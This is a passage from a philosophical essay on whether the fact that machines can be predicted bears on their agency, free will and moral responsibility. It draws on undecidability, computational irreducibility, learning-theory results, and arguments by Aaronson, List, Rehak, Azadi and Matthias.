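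Undecidability does not threaten conditional description. Turing's proof starts by handing H the complete code of the program and its input. What it rules out is a general method for answering questions that begin "will it ever". If the second premise of the predictability objection promises answers to all of those, it is false of programs with unlimited memory. If it promises only a forecast of the next thousand moves against a known opponent, the halting problem is no obstacle, because we can run a game program for a thousand moves and look. (*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) nevertheless makes undecidability a consequence of being autonomous.)

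Defenders of the premise usually add "in principle", and they need to specify which limits they are ignoring. Someone with unlimited time could compute the answer to every question about the behaviour of a program with limited memory, but not to every question about one with unlimited memory.

### Forecasts that take as long as the event

Running a program is a poor way to predict what it will do if the run takes as long as waiting to see. Some processes have a shortcut. If nobody touches the lever, we can find the position of Turing's wheel after a million clicks by dividing a million by three and looking at the remainder. For other processes, the only known way to find the millionth step is to work through all the steps before it.

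Langton's ant, for example, walks on a grid of black and white squares. It turns right on a black square and left on a white one, then changes the square's colour and moves forward. Starting from an all-white grid, it wanders apparently at random for about 10,000 steps. Then it repeats a pattern of 104 steps that carries it away in a straight line. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, reported that nobody had managed to derive this behaviour from the rules, and that a mathematician who had never seen the ant would have to simulate it to discover the pattern.

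In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram called such processes computationally irreducible and conjectured that most processes are irreducible. Under the simplest definition, a process is irreducible if nobody can reach step n without going through all n − 1 earlier steps. Zwirn points out that this definition is too strict, because a method that went through a slightly altered version of every step would count as a shortcut even if it saved no time.

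Zwirn and Delahaye therefore allow approximate steps. They define a process as irreducible if every method of computing its nth result has to produce a close approximation of each earlier result along the way. An approximation is close if turning it into the exact result takes only about 1/n of the time the fastest step-by-step computation needs to reach step n. They proved that no method can compute the nth result of an irreducible process faster than the fastest method that produces all the results in order.

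They did not prove that any such process exists. In 2023 Zwirn described this as still an open problem, even for Langton's ant and the other standard candidates. Zwirn and Delahaye did prove a weaker result, that a universal machine, which can run any other machine's program, cannot be sped up by much. So no general-purpose forecaster can work out what every program will do in far fewer steps than the program takes. Their proof uses a theorem about computing time, by which some problems that a machine can solve in about n² × (log n)² steps cannot be solved by any machine in about n² steps.

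This theorem is about infinite families of problems. For a single question, such as which move a program will make next, the fastest method is always a tiny program that prints the right answer, and the difficulty is knowing which answer to print. The theorem is also about the number of steps, not how long they take, so a faster computer can still produce a forecast in time, as it could for Alpha's games with Beta. This doesn't work if the program being predicted already runs on the fastest computer available.

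Online gradient descent is a standard way for a program to learn from examples one at a time, adjusting its weights slightly after each to reduce the error. *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang, 2018) proves that a carefully chosen list of examples, presented repeatedly in the same order, can make the weights carry out a computation of the programmer's choice. A weight of +1 stands for "true", −1 for "false" and 0 for a value not yet computed.

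One of their building blocks erases a value, and a single-weight version shows how examples can act as instructions. When the program receives an input x with a label y of +1 or −1, it adds yx to its weight w if ywx is less than 1, and otherwise leaves w unchanged.

| Weight at the start | After the input 2, labelled +1 | After the input 1, labelled −1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | 0 |

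Two examples reset the weight to 0, whatever it was before. Other short sequences of examples copy a value or combine two values logically, and these are enough to build any circuit.

Even the question "will the first weight ever become positive?" can then be at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. This class includes deciding which player can force a win in a version of chess on boards of any size. Almost all computer scientists believe that some problems in PSPACE have no fast solution. If they are right, no fast method can answer such questions about every learner of this kind. Unlike Wolfram's conjecture, this is a theorem about a common learning method, though it depends on a belief that Chatziafratis and colleagues acknowledged was unproved.

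The result also concerns the worst case, in which someone chooses the examples and their order to make the learner hard to predict. Ordinary training data may not have this effect. The result does not seem to apply to simpler learners at all. When a program fits a straight line by least squares, each pass through the data changes its weights by the same simple rule. For example, if each pass multiplies a single weight by 0.9 and adds 1, a weight that starts at 0 will be 10 × (1 − 0.9^t) after t passes. The formula gives 9.95 after 50 passes without computing the first 49.

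A rough forecast can still be possible when the details are unpredictable. In the cases that Chatziafratis and colleagues constructed for one type of learner, the weights drift towards a final value that is easy to describe, and the elaborate computation takes place in small movements around it. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) makes a similar argument in general terms. The motion of air molecules in a room is extremely complicated, yet a simple law relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature. The paper concludes that irreducibility reflects our failure to find the right variables.

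That goes too far, because the theorem about computing time holds whatever variables we choose. But the answer does depend on what we want to forecast. For example, a chess player could describe roughly how AlphaZero's play developed without being able to work out its weights. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram argues that the success of machine learning is connected with irreducibility, but this doesn't prove that any particular trained network lacks a shortcut.

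### Players who learn about each other

A learning opponent creates a difficulty that extra computing time may not remove. As Young (2007) wrote in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned." If A acts on what she has learned about B, B can observe this and change.

Foster and Young (2001) turned this into a theorem in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*. Their main example is matching pennies, essentially the game the coin program plays. A and B each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. In their version, the prizes are treats such as ice cream or crisps, and neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

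Each player tries to forecast the probability that the other will show heads, then makes the best reply. We assume for now that they care only about the present round. If A is certain to show tails, and B forecasts this correctly, B will show heads. But if A had correctly forecast B's choice, A would have shown heads too. So if both forecast correctly, at least one of them must choose at random.

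A perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both options are exactly equally good. Suppose B values the four outcomes as follows.

| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| A shows heads | −1 | +1 |
| A shows tails | +1.2 | −0.9 |

If B thinks A will show heads with probability p, then heads is worth 1.2 − 2.2p to B and tails is worth 1.9p − 0.9. These are equal only when p is 21/41, or about 51.2%, so at 51% B would show heads every time.

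B's forecast depends on the record of play. After ten rounds there are 4^10 possible records, so a given method of learning can produce at most about a million different forecasts. But B's tastes could be any numbers within some range, so the chance that one of those forecasts leaves B exactly indifferent between its choices is zero. The same holds after any number of rounds. So neither player ever chooses at random, and in every round at least one of them has made a bad forecast.

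Foster and Young's full theorem also covers players who plan ahead. It applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is almost exactly the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomize among all their options. The players must be perfectly rational, learn only from each other's actions, and be slightly uncertain about each other's payoffs. Under these conditions, for almost all payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning methods they use. That player's forecasts keep missing by a substantial amount for a positive fraction of the time.

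Foster and Young stressed that an outside observer may still find regularities in such a game. An observer who has both players' code can do much better. Suppose the coin program described at the beginning plays against an equally simple hider. The program guesses the hand that has held the coin more often, or the left hand if there is a tie. The hider puts the coin in the hand that the program has guessed less often, or in the right hand if there is a tie.

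| Rounds | Program guesses | Coin is in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | right |
| 2–3 | right | right |
| 4–6 | right | left |
| 7–10 | left | left |
| 11–15 | left | right |

After ten rounds the coin has been on the left seven times, so the program behaves as if left were the better bet. But the hider will choose right for the next five rounds. Each wrongly treats the other as if it chose at random with a fixed bias. Even so, anyone who knows both rules can write out this table before the game begins.

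The players in the theorem do not have each other's code, so the theorem, like the one about the medical AI, concerns prediction from behaviour and does not affect the second premise of the predictability objection. Foster and Young cite a result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer that rational players will come to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. John Nachbar objected that this condition is hard to meet in games like matching pennies. A player who expects the opponent to play like a biased coin will respond with long runs of definite choices, and so will not play like a biased coin.

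*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) uses a partner that works out in advance when a learner will change course. For some learners that calculation might never finish, so no program could act as this partner. The paper leaves open whether a program could learn to do well against every adaptive partner that is itself a program. In *The IMP game* (2016), one player tries to copy the other's algorithm while the other tries to differ, and no pair of strategies is in equilibrium.

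### A program that defies its forecast

Even a program that learns nothing can make forecasts of its moves fail. For example, a program could choose between left and right by reading a forecast of its move and doing the opposite. Any forecast it reads will be wrong, even if the forecaster has the program's code and unlimited time.

The program nevertheless has a complete conditional description with two entries. Anyone who knows which forecast it will read can predict its move perfectly. A forecaster could show it a card with "left" on it and put "right" in a sealed envelope, and the sealed prediction would be correct every time. The forecaster can know what the program will do but cannot tell the program, because announcing a forecast adds an input, and this rule never produces the move named in its input.

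Other rules allow a correct forecast even when the program reads it. Suppose the forecaster announces a probability p that the program will choose left, and the program then chooses left with probability 1 − p. If the forecaster announces 90%, the true probability is 10%. But if the forecaster announces 50%, the true probability is also 50%, so the forecast is correct. If the program's probability of choosing left changes without jumps as the announced probability changes, there is always at least one correct forecast to announce.

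Keeping the forecast in a sealed envelope doesn't help if the program can work it out for itself. The program could contain a copy of the forecaster's method, run it on its own code and then do the opposite of what the method predicts. The method would then be wrong about this program even if the forecaster told no one the result. D makes H fail in the same way, and mathematicians use a version of this argument to prove the theorem about computing time.

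However, the program has to run the forecaster's method before it chooses its move, so if the method takes 50 seconds, the program needs slightly more than 50 seconds. A second forecaster with a faster computer could run the program and predict the move before the program makes it. Someone could then write another program to defy the second forecaster, but it would take longer still or need a faster computer, and a third forecaster could predict it. The second premise of the predictability objection therefore holds if it means that, for each program with known inputs, some forecaster could predict the next move. It fails if it means that one forecaster, working within a fixed time, could do this for every program, including those that have a copy of the forecaster and enough time to use it.

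## Does it matter for agency whether a machine can be predicted?

The second premise of the predictability objection, that anyone who has a machine's program can in principle describe and predict the machine, therefore still holds in some senses. This makes the first premise, that anything we can describe and predict in this way is not an agent, more important. Some writers accept it and conclude that machines are not agents. Others accept it and look for systems that cannot be predicted. A third group thinks prediction is irrelevant to agency.

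### Determinism, outside goals and built-in chance

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, gives a current version of the objection. On this account, to act and not merely behave, a thing needs its own intention, an internal representation of its situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. Rehak argues that AI systems lack agency in this sense because people set their goals from outside and the systems then behave deterministically. A chatbot's answers vary because developers deliberately built in random parameters, so even the variation results from a human decision. When a system fails to do its job, the manufacturer modifies it, as one would a tool.

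Rehak is right that a random parameter does not produce agency, and this is true even when nobody added the randomness on purpose. One model gave 80 different answers about Richard Feynman with random choice turned off. The answers varied because the model's arithmetic depended on other users' requests, so it would be odd to treat the variation as the model's own doing.

The claim that these systems have no internal representation is harder to defend. The Sokoban network stores a plan of where it will push each box, and changing that plan changes the pushes. Anyone who denies that this is representation in the full sense would have to say what is missing. As for modification, doctors and employers also change people's behaviour, although people can usually refuse.

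Rehak limits the argument to systems short of artificial general intelligence, which Rehak takes to be a machine that truly learns for itself and has motives and consciousness. This limit is puzzling if determinism is what rules out agency, since such a machine might run on the same kind of computer and be just as deterministic. Perhaps the lack of consciousness and motives matters more to Rehak than determinism. If so, we learn little about whether a machine is an agent by successfully predicting what it will do.

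### A program that anyone can copy and rerun

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) gives a better reason to care about prediction. If an outsider could in practice predict everything a system does, Aaronson finds it hard to see why we should still say that it has free will. He is more interested in whether anyone could actually predict our choices than in whether the laws of physics determine them. The laws might be deterministic even if nobody could ever collect the data needed to predict what we do.

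For freedom, Aaronson also requires what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, in which nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes. He does not count radioactive decay as freedom, because physicists can calculate the chance that an atom will decay in the next hour, even though nobody can say when it will.

MENACE fails this test, because anyone who has counted its beads can calculate the probability of every move. Shaking the boxes makes the next move uncertain, but not free in Aaronson's sense.

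This version of the objection uses "predict" in much the same sense in both premises, so it avoids the shift in meaning that threatened the original. Here "predict" means giving the right probabilities for each possible input, which is close to its meaning in Aaronson's condition for freedom. In this sense, the second premise is true of any program whose code and state someone has.

Someone who cannot understand the program can still make such predictions by copying it. The state of a digital program is a string of digits, so anyone with access can copy it, give the copy an input, record the result, restore the original state and try again. The customer-service agent, for example, has a 63.7% chance of looking up an order. After 10,000 reruns, an observer's estimate would typically be within about half a percentage point of that figure.

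It may be impossible to do this to a person. According to the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no procedure can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Aaronson explores the possibility that some human choices depend on quantum states that have gone unmeasured since the beginning of the universe. If so, no scanner could copy a brain well enough to give even the right probabilities for everything its owner might do. He says he remains sceptical of this picture. If it is wrong, and someone eventually builds a good enough scanner, people will fail the test as well.

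In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson applied the point about copying to language models. If we dislike a model's poem, we can press a button and get another about as good, and then a thousand more. He concluded that an AI, at least as we use it now, never really commits to anything. The forty runs that researchers started from Eko agent 2's files raise the same difficulty. If agent 2 had built towers in half of those runs and thrown cubes about in the other half, we could not say which it had chosen to do.

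Aaronson admits that this complaint is in a sense unfair to AI, because it is about what people do with a program. If its owners ran the program once and then destroyed every copy, it would be as committed to its poem as any human poet.

Another objection to Aaronson's account involves a program that takes its random numbers from the movements of a gerbil in a box. If nobody can assign probabilities to what the gerbil does, nobody can assign them to what the program does, yet it seems implausible that the gerbil makes the program free. Aaronson replies that the program can be cleanly separated from the gerbil, since the program is digital, anyone can copy it, and it would work just as well with another source of random numbers. A brain may not divide so cleanly into a digital part that can be copied and a separate source of randomness.

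This reply seems right about the gerbil, but it raises a problem for the appeal to quantum states. The program with the gerbil is unpredictable, but the unpredictable part has no connection to the program's reasons for acting. Similarly, if an unmeasured quantum state in someone's brain tips them from tea to coffee, it is hard to see how that makes the choice more theirs. Aaronson can answer that he calls unpredictability necessary for free will, not sufficient. He needs that distinction anyway, because the weather may be as unpredictable as a brain, and nobody thinks it has free will.

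### Unpredictability as a mark of autonomy

In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Poria Azadi also ties agency to unpredictability, but uses the theory of computation to account for that unpredictability. On this approach, a deterministic system could count as an agent.

The most attractive part is computational sourcehood. Suppose nobody can predict a system accurately without reproducing the essential steps by which it reaches its decisions. Anyone who predicts it successfully has then carried out its decision-making earlier and somewhere else. The system would still be the source of its actions, because nothing simpler than those steps accounts for them. AlphaZero may be an example, since nobody knows how to forecast its moves reliably without running its network and search, or something very like them.

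Azadi also tries to prove that every autonomous system gives rise to undecidable questions about its behaviour. The definition of autonomy has three conditions, and a very simple program meets them. One example is a version of the coin program whose count cannot go above 3 or below −3.

| Condition for autonomy | The coin program with a limited count |
|---|---|
| Its internal state does not depend only on the present input | The new count depends on the old one |
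| Its own internal logic contributes to its actions | The guess depends on the count |
| It can read from its environment and write to it | It sees the coin and announces a guess |

According to the first theorem, any autonomous system that aims to achieve arbitrary goals must be Turing-complete, that is, able to carry out any computation a Turing machine can. The limited coin program has only seven possible states, so it is not Turing-complete.

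The proof starts with a universal Turing machine. It matches each state of this machine to a state of the agent, uses the environment as the machine's tape, and defines the agent's decision rule to be the machine's rule. The resulting system can compute anything computable. But an agent already has a decision rule, and the proof replaces it with a different one. This shows that some systems that meet the three conditions are universal, but not that all of them are.

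The proof then adds an argument by contradiction, which relies on the same construction and on a lemma that every behavioural question about a less powerful machine is decidable. The lemma is false, because no general method can determine whether a machine whose memory is limited to the length of its input accepts at least one input.

The phrase "arbitrary goals" could make the theorem hold, because a system that can achieve any goal can presumably carry out any computation. But the assumption then contains the conclusion, and no human can achieve every goal. The second theorem, that autonomy implies undecidability, omits the phrase from its opening statement, although its proof depends on the first theorem.

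Undecidable questions can also come from the environment. The person hiding the coin could run some other program one step per round, as the noughts-and-crosses player did, and move the coin from the left hand to the right if that program stopped. There would then be no general method for determining whether the coin program would ever guess right, but the opponent's complexity would not make the seven-state coin program autonomous.

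Azadi lists finite resources as a limitation of the framework, and it is a serious one because all actual agents have finite resources. Azadi also claims that AI systems cannot have genuine agency, however complex they are. This claim rests on extra requirements, such as the ability to produce actions that nobody could have listed in advance, and on another author's work. It does not follow from the theorems, which model an autonomous agent as a universal computer connected to an environment. If undecidability really were the mark of autonomy, machines would qualify as much as humans do.

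Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, uses the link between agency and unpredictability to analyse AI systems, and notices a paradox. An ideal optimiser always takes the best available action, so someone who knows its goal and its situation can predict what it will do. If agents have to be unpredictable, a system becomes less of an agent as it gets better at pursuing its goals.

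Kapelko's solution to the paradox is to identify the agent with its accumulated experience instead of its code. To predict the agent, an observer would need its whole past and the formula by which it optimises. That is a fair description of a learning program. But Kapelko grants that the agent's actions would be predictable from any single state, and a program's owner can usually copy its state, so the paradox returns for the owner. It seems simpler to give up the assumption that agents must be unpredictable.

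### Dice and toddlers

Being unpredictable does not make something an agent, since dice are unpredictable and are not agents. In the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "choice is not chance." Adding chance can even make a program worse at its task. If the Sokoban network rolled a die before every step and moved at random whenever it came up six, its steps would be harder to predict, and it would more often push a box against a wall and ruin the level. Unpredictability does help in some games, such as matching pennies. But being predictable is often useful when we are coordinating with friends, as a reply to Aaronson titled *I tend to see Knightian unpredictability as a necessary condition for free will* points out.

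Being predictable also doesn't seem to prevent something from being an agent. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* gives the example of a toddler who says "no" to every question. We can predict every answer while the phase lasts, even though the toddler is saying "no" in order to exercise free will.

This example doesn't refute Aaronson's condition, since parents can't predict everything a toddler does. To test the condition, imagine that a laboratory builds a machine that correctly predicts every choice a certain woman will make, and keeps it in a locked room. She knows nothing about it, and goes on comparing job offers and worrying about money as before. Aaronson distinguishes strong compatibilists, who would say that she still has free will, from weak ones, who think free will is compatible with deterministic laws but not with such a predictor.

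The weak position is awkward. If she lost her free will when the laboratory switched the machine on, she lost it because of an event across town that changed nothing in her. If she never had it, because the machine was always possible, then she lacked it because of whatever made the machine possible, which for Aaronson would be that someone could copy her in enough detail.

If a machine could predict a person's choices, its owners could use it to harm her. They could try a thousand versions of a contract on it and send her the one that it predicts she would sign. The program that learned to beat KataGo did something similar, using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Prediction is therefore connected to freedom, because a person or program that others can rerun at will is easy to manipulate. But we can only manipulate someone's choices if they make choices, so a con artist's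 victim is still an agent.

### Choosing at the right level

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) rejects the objection's first premise. He argues that a machine could have free will, which requires more than agency, and that neither a deterministic algorithm nor a correct prediction would prevent it.

He sets three conditions. A system must be an *intentional agent*, which means that it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have *alternative possibilities*, which means that there are different things it could do. And it must have *causal control*, which means that those beliefs and desires make the difference to its actions. To find out whether a system meets these conditions, we ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to describe it in these terms.

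List builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that anything is an intentional system if we can predict it usefully, and in many ways, by treating it as one. On Dennett's view, the right kind of predictability counts in favour of agency, as when we correctly expect a hungry friend to open the refrigerator. List uses himself as an example. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he still has a choice when the waiter comes.

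List argues that more than one action can be possible even in a deterministic system, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe it. If a computer version of MENACE stores the starting value for its random numbers, its complete stored data allow only one opening, but the bead counts alone allow three. Similarly, the complete state of someone's brain may allow only one order at a restaurant, while a description such as "thirsty, and has read the menu" allows several. List holds that agents and choices appear only in descriptions of this second kind, so the possibilities that matter for free will are the ones at that level.

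One objection is that we will always find more possibilities if we ignore some of the facts. A die has six possible results if we ignore exactly how it leaves the hand. List can agree about the die, which has no goals or beliefs and so fails his other conditions. He also requires us to use the level of description that best explains what the system does. Someone who thinks the only real possibilities are those left open by *all* the facts will still disagree. No experiment on a program could settle that disagreement, which is just as serious for human beings.

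The restaurant example raises a further difficulty. If List's dislike of alcohol is part of the high-level description, and he always acts on it, then that description also seems to allow only one kind of drink. His remarks on Martin Luther suggest that an option can remain open to someone even if we know they will refuse it. Luther supposedly said, when told to renounce his criticisms of the Church, that he could do no other. List thinks Luther could have renounced them, but only by abandoning his values, which he was unwilling to do.

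The condition of causal control is easier to test on actual programs. A belief or intention controls an action if the system would not have acted that way without it, and would still have acted that way with it in similar circumstances. Researchers studying Eko did something close to the first half of this test when they deleted notes and watched what the agents then failed to do. In the Sokoban network, changing the planned next action nearly always redirected the player, but changing the player's planned future movements did so only about half the time. By this measure, some of the network's plans control its actions much more firmly than others, which fits List's view that judgments of free will may come in degrees.

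### Does this make agency too cheap?

We can describe a thermostat as "believing" that the room is too cold, "wanting" it warmer and "choosing" to turn on the heating. If being describable in this way is enough to make something an agent, then a great many things are agents, and it is uninteresting to claim that a learning program is one.

List raises this objection himself, using the examples of a thermostat and a chess computer. He answers that we should not attribute free will to a system unless describing it in terms of choice is *clearly* better than the alternatives. For the thermostat, a mechanical description is simpler and explains just as much. He says the same of a chess computer that scores every legal move and plays the best, since a rule that maps each position to the next can describe its play without mentioning choice. He notes a possible reply, that if we need the computer's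 scoring function to state this rule, the description still relies on the computer's goals. Explaining human behavior without beliefs and goals is hopelessly impractical, and List thinks the same could be true of a complex enough AI system.

His verdict on the chess computer may not extend to AlphaZero. AlphaZero can be described without mentioning goals, but the description consists of millions of weights and a search, and nobody can use it to explain a move. If talk of choice is justified when a mechanical explanation is impractical, AlphaZero seems to qualify. But by that standard, a program could gain free will by being badly documented, and AlphaZero could lose its free will whenever researchers made progress in explaining it.

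List can avoid this because he is a realist about agency. Unlike Dennett, he treats a successful explanation in terms of beliefs and goals as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. He compares such an explanation to his driving licence, which indicates that he can drive but does not give him the ability, so he could still drive if he lost it. Likewise, when researchers discover how a network works, they change what we know about it without changing its capacities.

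For Floridi and Sanders, MENACE stops being an agent when an observer opens the matchboxes. But on List's account, opening a machine may provide the best evidence that it is an agent. For example, we learn more from the plan inside the Sokoban network than anyone could have learned by watching it play.

Examining a machine's internal workings can also give evidence against agency. In the "forgotten puzzles", Leela's chess network usually passed over a move it rated higher than the one it chose, so we can't explain its choice as the move it believed to be best. The network's complexity doesn't justify that explanation, since the weather is complex too, and attributing beliefs to a storm doesn't improve forecasts. To defend List's view, we have to show both that explanations in terms of beliefs and goals succeed and that their rivals are too long to use.

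His threshold remains vague, because "clearly superior" may mean different things to an engineer and to someone playing against the program. But experiments can at least inform the dispute about whether a particular program has reached it. Because that dispute is also about how the program works, someone who could predict every move without knowing why the program made it could contribute very little.

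### Goals that came from someone else

No result about prediction can refute Samuel's argument that his machine had no intentions of its own, which Rehak repeats for today's systems. But the argument faces another difficulty, because people do not choose their first goals either. We get them from our genes, our parents and where we grew up. List points out that nobody could have free will if it required control over everything that shaped our personality, preferences and beliefs. Anyone who makes the argument against machines must therefore explain why it matters that a machine's goals came from a designer.

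One explanation is that the designer intended the machine to have its goals, whereas evolution has no intentions. We can test whether this matters by imagining a second Sokoban network whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match the trained network's exactly. Nobody gave the second network its goal, yet both networks would make the same plans and push the same boxes, so it is hard to believe that only the second could be an agent.

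A more promising explanation is that people can examine the goals they were given and change them. Someone raised to value money may come to think it unimportant. Samuel's program could drop mobility from its formula but could never drop piece advantage. Eko is a less clear case. It chose its own activities on the island, but a file described it as curious and easily bored, and its training had presumably shaped what it found worth doing. We could investigate whether a program like this can revise its more basic goals by changing its circumstances and seeing what it does, or by looking for the goals in its weights. If it can, getting its first goals from outside would count against its agency no more than it does against ours.

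### Responsibility without foresight

Rehak wants to stop companies from using their machines to avoid responsibility, and argues that what a machine does results mainly from its designers' decisions. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias reached almost the opposite conclusion, on the grounds that the makers of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do.

He begins with the claim that we are responsible for something only if we have control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. An ordinary machine's manual states what it will do, so the operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for that, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. Similarly, we blame the person who lit a candle if it sets fire to a house, but the manufacturer if it explodes. No manual can list what a learning machine will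 do, because its behavior depends on where it has been working. It also learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable and its designer must allow them.

Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and someone loses a lot of money. He also imagines a robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping, and runs into a small child. In both cases, the manufacturer neither chose the behaviour nor knew that it would occur.

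One reply is that manufacturers can often predict how frequently such things will happen. Matthias rejected this because the fact that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that any particular lift won't make a mistake. But responsibility doesn't usually require a guarantee. If one lift in a thousand strands somebody each year, a company with 20,000 lifts in service should expect about 20 incidents a year. It can't predict which buildings they will happen in, but it can decide whether the number is acceptable, warn its customers and set aside money for compensation.

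Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts without a proper warning, but he called this a different point and added that there might be no safer system to sell. In his own examples, there probably is one. The designer could add a fixed rule that any call more than three minutes old takes priority over whatever the lift has learned. The lift could still adapt in ways nobody foresees, but a half-hour wait would be very unlikely unless the machinery failed. Similarly, the robot's makers could have limited its speed indoors without foreseeing the galloping, since anyone can foresee that a heavy toy may bump into a child.

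Treating the machine as an agent would not relieve the makers of this responsibility. List holds that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because a responsible agent must also be capable of moral thought. A lift could therefore meet his three conditions for free will without being something we could sensibly blame.

Matthias still seems to be right about cases in which nobody could have foreseen even the general kind of harm. Nobody could have written a rule against it, and it would be unfair to blame the makers. He observes that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. But such cases may not stay blameless for long. Before 2022, few people had reason to worry about how KataGo judged rings of stones. Since then, anyone who relies on a similar network for something more important than a game has had reason to test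 it for hidden weaknesses, even if they can't predict its next move.
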